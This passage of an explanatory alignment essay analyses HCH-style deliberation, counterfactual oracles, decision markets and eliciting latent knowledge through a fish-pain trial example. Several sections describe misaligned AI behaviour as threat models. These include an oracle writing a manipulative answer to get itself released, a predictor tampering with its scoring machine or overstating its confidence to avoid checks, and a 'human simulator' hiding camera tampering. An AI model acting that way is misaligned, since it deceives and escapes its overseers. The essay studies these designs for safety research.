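| One imagined trial | 56% |
| Many trials in one imagined world | 58% |
| The average over many imagined worlds | 70% |
| One real trial | 90% |

Knowing what people would conclude after each result is still useful. A plan written in advance may not cover fish that swim in circles, but an imagined vet who sees them swimming this way can look more closely and decide what it means. This works for any result the AI thinks of, including ones Hugh never thought of.

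Imagined trials can also show whether a real one is worth running. Leake and Persson suggest averaging as a simple way to combine an action's scores under different hypotheses about the world. Suppose a correct verdict on the fishing method scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Averaged over the imagined results, a ban scores 0.70 and no ban 0.30. Running the real trial and following its result scores 0.90, minus whatever weight is given to injuring sixty fish. If the trial were too inaccurate to change the verdict, the AI could learn this from the imagined trials without injuring any real fish.

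### When the AI knows more than the person

So far Hugh and the AI have had the same beliefs. Suppose instead that Hugh's probability of fish pain is 70% and the AI, which has read far more about fish, puts it at 95%. The AI's imagined trials now come out positive

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%

of the time. If Hugh sees the results from many imagined worlds and knows how the AI produced them, he can work backward from 86% to the AI's 95%. He has learned something about real fish, because the AI's beliefs rest on real evidence that he hadn't seen.

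Hugh could have learned the same thing by asking the AI for its probability. An imagined laboratory is more helpful when he doesn't know what to ask. The AI might know from hatchery records that the painkiller makes this species swim in circles. Hugh wouldn't think to ask about that, but he would see it in the tank. An AI that had studied Hugh's brain closely might also know whether he would like pineapple, and an imagined Hugh could find out by eating a slice.

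All this depends on the AI putting its own beliefs into the imagined world. Christiano and colleagues want training to produce what they call a direct translator, which puts the AI's own picture of the world into terms people understand. They warn that it might instead produce a human simulator, which gives the answers a person would give after watching the video. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, even though the AI had to work out the tampering to predict the video. The two give the same answers on the training questions if people always label those correctly, so developers can't tell from good training results which one they have.

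If a human simulator filled in the fish trials, it would use Hugh's 70% and return positive results 66% of the time, whatever the AI itself knew. Hugh would think an expert agreed with him, but the results would only reflect his own opinion.

### People who realize that they are hypothetical

The people in these imagined worlds may work out that their world is imagined. In the 2012 version, Christiano expected this to be one of the first things they realized, since nobody in the real world has an infinitely powerful computer. In QACI, Hugh knows as soon as he finds a readable question in the file, because the real file contained noise.

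The discovery could change what they care about. Christiano said that his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation. Hugh might decide that imagined people matter a great deal and tell the AI to serve them. A critic of the 2012 version had a similar fear, that if human values are largely selfish, the simulated people might make the AI care about them and not about us. Or Hugh might decide that nothing in his world matters and injure as many fish as he likes. Either way, his attitude to suffering would have changed for reasons unrelated to real fish.

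This is one reason Christiano wanted the people in ARC's chain to be indistinguishable from real ones. Ideally, none of them would ever conclude that they were one of the people responsible for working out the AI's goal. Dai asked how that could work at the end of the chain, where the last person is busy with a life of their own. To get their opinion on what Hugh should do today, somebody might copy them into a virtual environment and explain Hugh's situation. But then the copy would know that it wasn't in the real world.

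Christiano replied that nobody should ask the people about Hugh's situation. Each person would say only what they wanted for their own future, much as they might give instructions to their own AI. If the AI in that future couldn't deliver what they wanted, perhaps because it had failed to gather enough resources earlier, the real AI would back up and consider a different future. The people wouldn't know this was about to happen.

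Christiano didn't think the strongest form of this could work. People might become wiser and realize that something in their past had been a mistake. If they admitted it, the AI might abandon their future, and they would never exist. So if they came to think the fish trial had been cruel and that nobody should have run it, they would have a selfish reason to claim they were happy with how things had gone. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this, though he thought many other approaches had similar but worse problems.

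Keeping people unaware that they are imagined also creates a problem specific to experiments, because they will believe their laboratory results. After a positive trial they will put the probability of pain at 95%, and they can't allow for the fact that the result came from the AI's beliefs. People who know they are imagined can give the result less weight, but then they no longer react as real people would to a real result, and that reaction was the main thing the trial could show. The AI could leave people unaware and do the averaging itself. Their reactions would then be realistic, but the average would contain nothing about fish that the AI didn't already believe.

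## The view that an AI should predict the results, with a few experiments run as checks

An imagined laboratory can only return results that reflect the AI's existing beliefs. On the third view, this is acceptable as long as the AI has extensive knowledge and reports it accurately. The node that wants to test 60 fish describes the trial, and an AI model called a predictor predicts the result. It might give an 86% chance that the painkiller group feeds sooner. The node uses that figure instead of running the trial, which would have injured fish.

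People run a small share of the requested experiments and compare the results with the AI's predictions to see how reliable the predictions are. The nodes are imaginary, so the requests come from the people who play them in amplification and distillation, or from an AI that works through part of the tree to estimate HCH's answer.

People could do all the checking beforehand and then freeze the predictor. Its predictions would be part of the data HCH starts with, and no real results would enter during the deliberation. But people would have to guess which experiments the nodes would ask about. Drawing the checks from the nodes' actual requests would test the predictor on the right questions, but it would let some real results into the deliberation.

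### Rewarding the AI only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to reward an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for accurate answers without rewarding it for influencing its readers. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would get its readers to release the oracle from confinement, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes its reward would then give that answer to every question. Switching it off before anyone read the answer would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to be useful.

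Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, depends on a random event called erasure. Most of the time there is no erasure. The oracle gets a reward of zero, its work ends, and people then read what it wrote. Occasionally an erasure happens and nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and pays a reward according to how close the answer was. The reward is

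R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, F is what actually happened, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if the oracle expects to do best by reporting its real expectation. One example is S = -(F - o)².

Let F be 1 if the fish trial comes out positive and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the oracle's own probability of a positive result is 86%. An answer of 0.86 has an expected score of about -0.12. Claiming certainty lowers this to -0.14, and answering 0.5 lowers it to -0.25. In general the expected score is

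-Var(F) - (o - E(F))²,

and the answer affects only the second term, which is highest when o equals the oracle's expectation.

Suppose the oracle could write a message that would make its readers release it. If they read the message, the oracle's reward is zero whether or not they release it. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the message, and the manipulative text only makes the prediction worse. So the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, provided it can't tamper with the automated scoring.

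To adapt this to experiments, suppose an erasure happens with probability ε. When it does, the system withholds the prediction, technicians run the trial, and the node gets the real result. Otherwise the node gets the prediction and nobody runs the trial. The oracle's expected reward is ε times its expected score, so lowering ε reduces the expected reward without changing which answer earns the most.

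Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people actually test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Likewise, a government that planned to save money by quietly skipping the fish trials would undermine the predictions it relied on, because the oracle would no longer have an incentive to get them right.

### When the forecast can change the outcome

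Some outcomes depend on what people expect. One question about the fishing ban was what the crews would do for a living afterward. If the government published a forecast that most of them would work in the cannery, the cannery might expand and the crews might turn down other jobs, so the forecast would come true partly because people had read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated a case like this with 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network to predict each company's profit. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made fixed profits from 0 to 25. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. So a company that would have made 6 on its own made

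0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

after a published prediction of 6.

A network that learned from published predictions could instead settle on 10.5 for the same company. That prediction would be exactly right once people had read it, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, so its predictions tended toward 6. Its error fell to zero on the erased cases but not on the published ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

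That is sometimes more useful to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a technical paper on designs of this kind, points out that people who ask an oracle to warn them about future dangers want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. If the crews' node asks how many families would lose their income without help, it wants the number that would prompt the government to help them, even though that help would make the number wrong.

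A prediction can affect the feeding trial only through people. For example, an observer who expects the painkiller to work may be quicker to record that a fish is feeding. Keeping the prediction from the laboratory staff prevents this and doesn't require any erasure. So withholding the prediction from its readers hardly matters in the fish trial, although running some randomly chosen trials still matters.

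In the 2021 paper's version, erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. The AI works out which answer would predict best if nobody read it, and people then read every answer. This removes the incentive to manipulate without withholding any answers. But it doesn't require anyone to run a trial, so people would need another way to find out whether the AI's predictions about fish were accurate.

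### Learning from a random sample of requests

Wei Dai put the idea in more familiar terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In supervised learning, a model gives an answer, a program compares it with the correct answer, and the model adjusts. On Dai's account, Armstrong's "erasure" just means the system has selected a question for training. People must obtain the correct answer independently of the model's output, and the model must keep learning as long as anyone uses it.

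The system selects questions at random after the model has answered. This matters because, as Christiano explains in a passage Dai quotes, if the model can't predict which questions the system will select, those questions can't differ noticeably from the rest. A model trained on a thousand old fish studies doesn't have this guarantee, because the nodes may ask about species and drugs that none of the studies covered. Under random selection, odd requests are as likely as ordinary ones to lead to a real trial.

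Dai also listed problems that this doesn't solve, and thought it misleading to call the design safe without qualification. The model might do badly, even dangerously, while adjusting to a new kind of question. A hostile group might gain control of the scoring. Training might produce a model that tries to do something other than score well on the current question.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the model might find a way to interfere with the machine that calculates the score, since the machine is a physical object. Dai answered that this seemed much less likely if a secure system stored the prediction and used a simple formula to compare it with the result. But he also described two models that would behave identically whenever interference was impossible. One tries to predict the real result, and the other tries to make the scoring machine record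 a good score. Even the first might try to bring the real result closer to its prediction. An obvious precaution in the fish trial is to give the predictor no control over the tanks, the feeding equipment or the choice of fish.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might take this into account and predict what will happen once people have read the second oracle's answer, instead of what would happen if they read no forecast. Nodes in HCH could easily break this rule, since hundreds of copies of one person may well think of the same experiment. The system would have to recognize duplicate requests and withhold the prediction from all of them or none. This precaution is important for the question about the crews and hardly matters for the one about the fish.

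### How many trials it takes to find an error

Suppose the nodes make 10,000 requests (an arbitrary figure) and ε is 1%. People then run about 100 trials. At 60 fish per trial, that takes 6,000 fish, compared with 600,000 if people ran every trial.

Suppose also that the predictor gets one request in 1,000 completely wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen trials include at least one of its errors is

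1 - 0.999^n.

For 100 trials this is only about 9.5%. To find n for a 95% chance, set 0.999^n equal to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.

| Real trials | Fish used | Chance of catching an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 30,000 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 180,000 | 95% |

So people would have to run about 3,000 of the 10,000 trials to have a good chance of discovering that the predictor sometimes fails, which removes a good part of the savings from prediction. A hundred trials would almost certainly expose a predictor that was wrong on one request in 20, but if all hundred agreed with the predictions, the true error rate could still easily be 2%, or 200 wrong answers among the 10,000.

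The calculation also assumes that people can recognize an error. A single negative result doesn't show that a forecast of 86% was wrong, because such forecasts should fail 14% of the time. People have to look at many forecasts together. Out of 100 forecasts made with 90% confidence, 90 should come true, give or take three. If only 70 did, the predictor would clearly be overconfident, but 88 would be no evidence of a problem.

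Some errors are more serious than others. If the fish trial determines whether the government bans the method, while 9,000 other requests concern details that nobody will use, people should check the important requests more often. They could run 9 trials from the 9,000 minor requests and 91 from the remaining 1,000. This still takes about 100 trials, but an important request is now about nine times as likely to get one. More errors will get through among the minor requests, so somebody has to judge correctly which ones are minor.

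If the predictions decided which trials to run, the predictor could avoid being scored. Suppose people ran only the trials for which it gave a probability between 40% and 60%. If its best estimate of the chance of a positive result was 50%, reporting that would lead to a trial and an expected score of -0.25. Reporting 61% would lead to no trial and a score of zero, so the predictor would do better by overstating its confidence.

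### Experiments that nobody will ever run

Decision markets have the same difficulty. Experts forecast what would happen under each of several options, and somebody uses the forecasts to choose one. The market can score only the forecasts for the chosen option, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market forecast of the chance of finishing on time is 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. If she instead pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and she can expect to profit from correcting A's figure.

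Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for such an expert only if every option has some chance of being chosen. In the proof, two experts disagree only about an option that the manager will never choose. Both would expect the same score from any given set of forecasts, because that option never affects the score. Honesty would require them to report different forecasts, so it can't be the uniquely best policy for both.

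If every option does have a chance, there is a simple rule that works. The manager chooses at random, with probability d_a for option a, and divides the usual score for that option by d_a. In the expert's expected score, the probability cancels out:

d_a × (1/d_a) × S = S.

She therefore has no reason to care which option the manager is likely to choose. But a score normally worth $100 becomes $10,000 for an option with a 1% chance, and the amount the manager might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

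Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that the result also applies when there is only one expert. This matters because HCH would probably use one predictor rather than a market. The ordinary counterfactual oracle meets the condition because every request has the same chance ε of a real trial, whatever the prediction. A rule that runs a trial only when the prediction looks doubtful does not meet it.

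Some experiments must never be run, even as occasional checks. For example, a node might want to know whether a new virus would spread from a salmon farm to wild fish, but nobody should release the virus to find out. If each of 10,000 such experiments had a one-in-a-million chance of being run, there would be about a 1% chance of running at least one, and the scores would have to be a million times the usual size. But if people rule out the release completely, no scoring rule can make honesty about its result the uniquely best policy.

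This doesn't show that the predictor would lie about the virus. It might use the same knowledge and method for every question, and people could test it on questions that are safer to check, such as whether the virus passes between fish in a sealed tank. But they would be assuming that if the predictor is honest about experiments that can earn it a reward, it will also be honest about the rest.

The 2014 paper also describes a way to avoid random choices. A decision maker can ask a single expert to recommend an option and pay her according to how well that option turns out. For a broad class of preferences, she then does best by recommending the option the decision maker would most prefer. An AI could advise the government in this way on whether to ban the fishing method. But a node in the middle of HCH usually needs a fact to reason with, and a recommendation doesn't tell it whether the fish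 feel pain.

### How well current AI systems predict experiments

Even a predictor that reports everything it knows is useful only if it knows enough. The earlier calculation started with a 70% chance that the fish feel pain and a trial that gives the right result 90% of the time. Suppose a predictor correctly states the trial's result a fraction r of the time, whichever way the trial comes out, and its mistakes have nothing else to do with fish pain. The prediction then agrees with the truth about pain with probability

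0.9r + 0.1(1 - r) = 0.1 + 0.8r.

As with the trial itself, this has to be above 0.7 to affect the verdict, so r has to be above 75%.

| How often the predictor gets the trial's result right | How often the best verdict on pain is right |
|---|---|
| 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

In laboratory science, AI systems don't seem to be reliably past that threshold. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. An AI agent received a description of the experiments and had up to eight hours to rank them by result, for example to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each would yield. It could search the web and run simulations, but the rules barred it from looking up the answers.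 A perfect ranking scored 1, and random rankings averaged 0.

On 100 tasks from published papers, average scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. If the measurements follow a roughly bell-shaped pattern, a score of 0.478 means putting about two pairs out of three in the right order. Predicting the fish trial also means ordering a pair, by which group feeds sooner, so a predictor at this level would probably fall short of 75%. But the researchers left out easy comparisons, such as results that rise steadily with the dose, and chose many tasks partly for their difficulty, so an ordinary request from a node might be easier.

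Tu and colleagues also used 16 tasks based on unpublished laboratory work, which no model could have remembered or found online. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups they tested did significantly better than random on these tasks, so the models have some ability to predict new experiments. But more thinking didn't detectably help. GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one and scored no better.

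The agents' rankings also agreed with one another more closely (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). A node that got the same answer from five predictors might therefore mistake a shared error for strong evidence, so asking more models is a poor substitute for running some of the trials.

If predictors could at least tell when they were likely to be wrong, people could run the doubtful trials, under a rule that didn't reward false confidence. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions drawn from physics, biology and chemistry papers that appeared after March 2025. The 15 models, which are now a generation or more old, answered 14% to 26% correctly without web search, and human experts answered about 20% correctly. The experts were right only about 5% of the time when they thought a question needed a real experiment, but about 80% of the time when they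 thought reasoning could settle it. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how confident they said they were.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test in which models read a series of biological results and gave the probability that a hypothesis was true. Without special training, they did about as well as a forecaster who always gives the average rate. Training with strictly proper scoring rules, the kind the counterfactual oracle uses, made their probabilities significantly more accurate. The trained model was also 2.5 times as efficient as the best leading model at choosing which experiments to run next. This is good evidence for the scoring part of the proposal, though the researchers trained on existing data and not on erasures.

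Forecasts of economics experiments look considerably better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered before their trials and asked how large the effects would be. She used results that first became public after each model's knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers.

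The models in Vivalt's study also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Each gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. But the sample contains only trials with detailed plans and results that she could match to the questions, and these may be the easiest to forecast. Many of the effects were also small, so always predicting zero was fairly accurate.

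Survey results may be even easier to predict. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, had the much older GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects they calculated from these answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy remained high for unpublished studies. One would expect this of a model trained mostly on things people have written, and it is little evidence of how well a model would predict experiments on fish.

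Lifelike simulations can still be wrong about the effect of a treatment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that simulations matching people's survey answers about equally well differed widely in how accurately they predicted an intervention's effects. Adjusting the instructions to make the answers more realistic sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. A predictor might likewise give believable feeding times for each of 60 fish but get the difference between the painkiller and the salt water wrong. People who check it should compare the predicted difference with the one found in a real trial and ignore how realistic the feeding times seem.

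The predictor could also learn from the real trials. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), language models that had seen 100 examples from a new dataset predicted further values about as well as the best conventional methods. The test covered six datasets released after the models' training, three of them experimental. A predictor might therefore learn quite a lot from a hundred trials on similar fish. But if the hundred trials were spread over everything HCH asks about, only a few would involve fish, and probably none would involve the drug in question.

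### Predicting with theories

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a different kind of predictor in 2025. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without having goals to pursue in it. One part would produce theories that could account for the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of how uncertain they were. The ideal version weighs every theory T by its probability given the data D:

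P(result | D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(result | T).

Suppose there are three theories about the fish. On the first, which has a probability of 60%, the injury hurts and the painkiller relieves it. On the second, at 30%, the fish feel nothing and the drug has no effect on feeding. On the third, at 10%, they feel nothing but the drug makes them hungry. If the first and third theories each give a 90% chance that the treated fish feed sooner, and the second gives 10%, the prediction is

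0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 66%.

Seeing the theories helps the node more than the 66% figure does. A positive result wouldn't rule out the third theory, so the planned trial is less informative than it looks. It would be better to start by giving the drug to uninjured fish to see whether it makes them hungry. The fish would undergo nothing worse than an injection.

A predictor without goals would also have no reason to manipulate its readers, so it might not need erasure. But developers would still have to train it and make sure that its stated probabilities were the ones it actually used. That is difficult for a question like whether fish feel pain. Technicians can measure when a fish starts to feed and score a prediction about it, but they can't directly score an answer about pain because nobody can measure the pain itself.

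In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about questions of this sort. They call a fact latent if the people training the AI can't observe it, and an answer honest if it states what the AI considers most probable. They compare an honest AI with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge to be true and is a more general version of the human simulator from ARC's report.

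The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the AI can learn the pattern of the mistakes, every AI that performs as well as possible under the training objective is an evaluation simulator, and none is honest. For example, if biologists always marked "no pain" as correct for fish that kept swimming, the AI with the best score would have learned to agree with them.

In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. The honest AI and the simulator then do equally well in training, as in the diamond example, and a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable AI over another may produce either. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that judges whether code is correct. It can learn to recognize correct code or to predict what a human engineer would say about it, and the two judgments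 differ only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

They conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how often it will. It also doesn't rule out methods that favor some capable AIs over others, such as ones that reward an AI partly for what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. The researchers state that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. Its defenders would have to show that building it around explicit theories makes training favor the honest version.

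Random trials protect against part of this problem. If every request has some chance of a real trial, and instruments record the result, the predictor can't do better by guessing what a biologist would believe about feeding times. The theorem is more worrying for predictions about the virus that nobody will release, because people would have to judge them without seeing the outcome. It is also worrying for any direct question about pain, however many fish people test.

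A cautious node would therefore ask the predictor only about things that a trial could measure, and work backward from the forecast to the chance of pain, as Hugh could with the imagined trials. But to do that, it has to assume that the trial is right 90% of the time. That is a claim about how well feeding times reveal pain, and no number of feeding trials can check it.

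## The view that real experiments should be run between rounds of deliberation

Even a good predictor needs some real trials to stay accurate. On the fourth view, people run every trial they approve, and HCH gets the actual results. With the earlier numbers, a real painkiller trial raises the chance of a correct verdict on fish pain from 70% to 90%, which an imagined trial can't do. But whether HCH still has a definite answer depends on when the trials take place.

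### What happens if any node can act at once

In the simplest version, an AI or a team of people works through the tree, and whenever a node calls for an experiment, technicians run it immediately and send back the result.

Suppose the laboratory has only 60 fish of the right species, and two nodes want them. One wants the painkiller trial, in which technicians watch the fish for a day after the injury. The other wants a stress test, in which technicians chase the fish with a net and time how long they take to start feeding again. Healthy fish take two days and injured fish take four.

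| | Painkiller trial | Stress trial |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller trial goes first | Treated fish feed sooner | Fish take four days to recover |
| Stress trial goes first | No difference, because no fish are eating | Fish take two days to recover |

If the chase comes first, the painkiller node gets a negative result and lowers its probability of pain from 70% to 21%. If the chase comes second, the node gets a positive result and raises the probability to 95%. In either case it doesn't know about the chase, because a node sees only its own question and the answers to questions it asks. So the same person, with the same question and the same data, may ban or allow the fishing method depending on which trial went first.

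The definition of HCH doesn't specify an order for the branches of the tree, so an AI can work through them one at a time, in any sequence, or all together. If 20 trials need the same tank, they can be run in 20! orders, or about 2.4 quintillion. The date matters too. Many fish eat less in cold water, so a trial in January might come out differently from the same trial in July.

A mathematical function always returns the same output for the same input, regardless of when it is used or what else has been computed. HCH needs this property because its definition requires a single rule for how the machine answers each question, wherever the question comes up in the tree. If nodes can act, the machine's answer to "Do these fish feel pain?" depends on what other nodes have already done to the fish. No rule that takes only the question and the original data can give that answer, so "what HCH would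 conclude" no longer refers to anything definite.

This also causes practical problems. An AI that estimates a function can work through a node twice to check its answer, but if the node acts, the check injures another 60 fish. A node's job is also harder to define. Ought wants each worker to return whatever is most helpful to the worker who asked. A node that orders the chase might do this perfectly and still ruin a trial in a distant part of the tree.

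Looking something up is usually harmless. Ought suggests that workers can search Google or Wikipedia if the information changes slowly compared with the time they need to solve the problem. After one node reads a study of fish nerves, the study is still the same for the next node.

For anything that does change, one of Ought's suggestions works like a ticket that nobody can copy. A node that passes the ticket to another node loses its own access. Using the ticket consumes it, and the reply comes with a new ticket for the next use. A node above the two rivals could give the painkiller node a ticket for the tank, then pass the replacement to the stress node. The order would then be part of the deliberation, and the state of the tank would be part of each node's input. If s is the state before a trial and s′ the state afterward, the node computes

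(q, s) → (answer, s′),

which is a function again.

But a ticket for the tank covers only the tank. Two trials in separate tanks may share a technician or a water supply. A newspaper report on one trial may change what the crews say when another node surveys them. To rule out all such interference, the nodes would have to take turns with a single ticket for the whole world.

### Ending the round with a request

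Ought's other suggestion avoids this by keeping all actions out of the tree. Applied to HCH, it means a round of deliberation returns either an answer or a request for an experiment. People outside HCH decide whether to run the experiment. If they do, they add the result to the question and start a new round.

In the fishing example, the painkiller and stress nodes each tell the node above which trial they want and how each possible result would change their answer. A node above both sees that they want the same fish, so it can decide how to order the trials. It can ask for the painkiller trial first and a few weeks' rest before the chase, or drop the chase because it wouldn't affect the decision about the ban. The top node then returns the request, and the round ends.

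Let q be the question, D the original data, and h the record of all experiments so far and their results. The record starts out empty. Each round computes

G(q, D, h) = an answer or a request.

G is HCH with a longer question, so it is as well defined as HCH. During a round, no information enters from outside and no node affects the world. Anyone who repeats the round with the same q, D and h gets the same output, regardless of the date or the order in which they evaluate the branches. The real fish affect the process only between rounds, when a line recording their behavior is added to h.

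Every round starts from scratch, so the Hugh at the top of the second round doesn't remember the first. Ought suggests that one round can leave notes for the next. It also suggests keeping track of which parts of the earlier work depended on the new observation, so that people redo only those parts. A result about fish pain affects the pain node and the node at the top, but not the node that estimated the size of the catch. In a tree with five levels where every node above the bottom asks ten others, there are

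1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

nodes. If a new result matters to just one node at the bottom, people have to redo only the five nodes on the path from there to the top, unless one of those five now asks different questions. They can safely reuse the other answers because a node's answer can't change while its input stays the same.

### The same policy, one step at a time

Working in rounds leads to the same actions as a complete plan made in advance, with far less writing. A plan for 20 yes-or-no experiments needs a final answer for each of the 2^20 possible records. If HCH chooses each experiment in light of the earlier results, the plan also has to name the next experiment at every earlier point, which takes

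1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^19 = 1,048,575

more entries. That makes 2,097,151 in all. In practice the experiments produce only one record, so people who work in rounds need 20 requests and one final answer.

The two methods agree as long as each experiment gives the same result under both. Both start with an empty record. Whenever their records match, both call for the same next experiment, because each uses G's output for that record. Their records then match after that experiment too, and this continues until both methods give the same final answer.

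The argument assumes that Hugh reacts to a result he imagines while planning as he would to the same result in a real report, but he might take more care over the real one. The rounds must also be short enough that the fish don't change in the meantime. Rounds work better when the result is a surprise, such as the fish swimming in circles, because people can give HCH any record.

Programmers faced a similar problem with purely functional languages, in which programs consist of mathematical functions. Printing a line or reading a file is an act, and its effect can depend on when it happens. Peyton Jones and Wadler (1993), in *Imperative functional programming*, wrote that input and output had always seemed one of the less satisfactory features of such languages. The functional language Haskell already had one solution, which *I/O is not a monad* traces to the Haskell 1.2 report of March 1992.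 A program had the type

Dialogue = [Response] → [Request],

which means that it was a function from a list of responses to a list of requests. Hackage's *dialogue-0.1.0* (2022), a software package that recreates this system, explains that the requests go to the operating system, which returns the responses. The lists are "lazy", meaning that the program works out each item only when it needs it. It can therefore make its first request before it has received a response. The program remains a function, and the operating system does the printing and reading. In HCH, people and laboratories do the operating system's job.

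Peyton Jones and Wadler proposed a different model, in which a program can describe an action without performing it and attach a function that takes the action's result and returns the next action. A plan can therefore name the first experiment and attach a rule for continuing from its result, instead of listing a million records. For HCH, the rule is to run another round of deliberation.

### An answer that depends on past experiments

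Unlike the answer of a sealed HCH, an answer reached in rounds depends on which experiments people have run and how they came out.

Suppose two governments start with the same data, and each runs its own painkiller trial. Each trial gives the right result 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results conflict with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

One government then puts the probability of pain at 95% and bans the method, while the other puts it at 21% and allows it. Neither has made a mistake, and both are following HCH's conclusion.

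The two governments can resolve this disagreement by sharing their records. One positive and one negative result from equally accurate trials cancel out, so both governments return to 70%, and any further trial moves both the same way. An ideal reasoner reaches the same probability whatever order the results arrive in. Real people often don't, because they tend to hold on to their first impressions. But HCH starts every round with the same Hugh, who reads the whole record at once and hasn't spent months defending a conclusion from an earlier round. People could also sort the record by subject before he reads it, so he doesn't see which result came first.

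Experiments that nobody ran are harder to make up for. If the first trial wrongly suggests that the fish feel nothing, HCH may stop investigating pain and use its remaining requests to study the crews' jobs, whereas after a positive result it might have asked for three more trials on pain. A government sees only one course of events, so it may never find out what the other requests would have revealed.

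This makes HCH a less stable goal, because two AIs share that goal only if they use the same record. Somebody could instead define the goal as whatever HCH would conclude after every experiment worth running. That goal doesn't depend on the date, but it depends on results nobody has yet, and different sequences of experiments might still lead to different final answers.

### Experiments that change what they measure

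The fish trial barely affects the fishing industry, but other experiments would affect it more. For example, the most direct way to find out what the crews would do after a ban is to impose one for a year.

Suppose 200 people fish from one harbor, and HCH would support a permanent ban there only if it put no more than 150 of them out of work. Before the trial, HCH would oppose the ban. During the trial year, 80 of them sell their boats and take permanent jobs at the cannery. A permanent ban would now put at most 120 people out of work, so HCH supports it in the next round. Its reasoning is correct both times. But the trial did some of the damage HCH had worried about, and HCH no longer counts that damage against the ban because it has already happened.

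The result is still useful evidence about other places. If 80 of 200 people found other work in one harbor, the government can make a better guess about a similar harbor 50 miles away, where the crews still have their boats. This is a good reason to run such experiments on a small scale and away from the place HCH has to judge.

The government could also put a date in the question, asking whether a ban was justified given the harbor as it stood before the trial, so that the experiment can't change the question. But HCH might then advise protecting a fishing fleet that no longer exists. A sensible government would probably ask the question both with and without the date, and treat a difference between the answers as a sign of how much its experiment had changed the harbor.

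The experiment doesn't change the person judging it. The crews may get used to the cannery and stop missing the sea, but Hugh only reads about their year, and each round starts with him as the definition first specified him. This protects his values from gradual change, but he also never gains the kind of understanding that Mill thought people got from trying a way of life.

### Who approves a request

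Somebody outside HCH has to decide whether to run each experiment it requests. If technicians automatically did whatever HCH asked, its nodes would once again be acting on the world, though after a delay, and nobody would stop a harmful request. But the people deciding have less insight than HCH. A request may depend on the work of millions of nodes, and the people deciding may have only a few days to consider it.

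The fish trial would be easy to judge, but a request to play 60 fish a particular tone at dawn for three weeks, supported by ten thousand pages of argument, would be much harder. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Christiano describes the same difficulty with an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and gives reasons nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which permanently rules out a large range of things the AI could do.

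Approvers who refuse whatever they don't understand may also get worse requests. Suppose HCH can ask for a complicated trial that is right 90% of the time or a simple one that is right 80% of the time. The approvers would certainly allow the simple trial, but they would allow the complicated one only with probability p. If they refuse, HCH has to fall back on the original data and is right 70% of the time. Asking for the complicated trial therefore gives a correct verdict with probability

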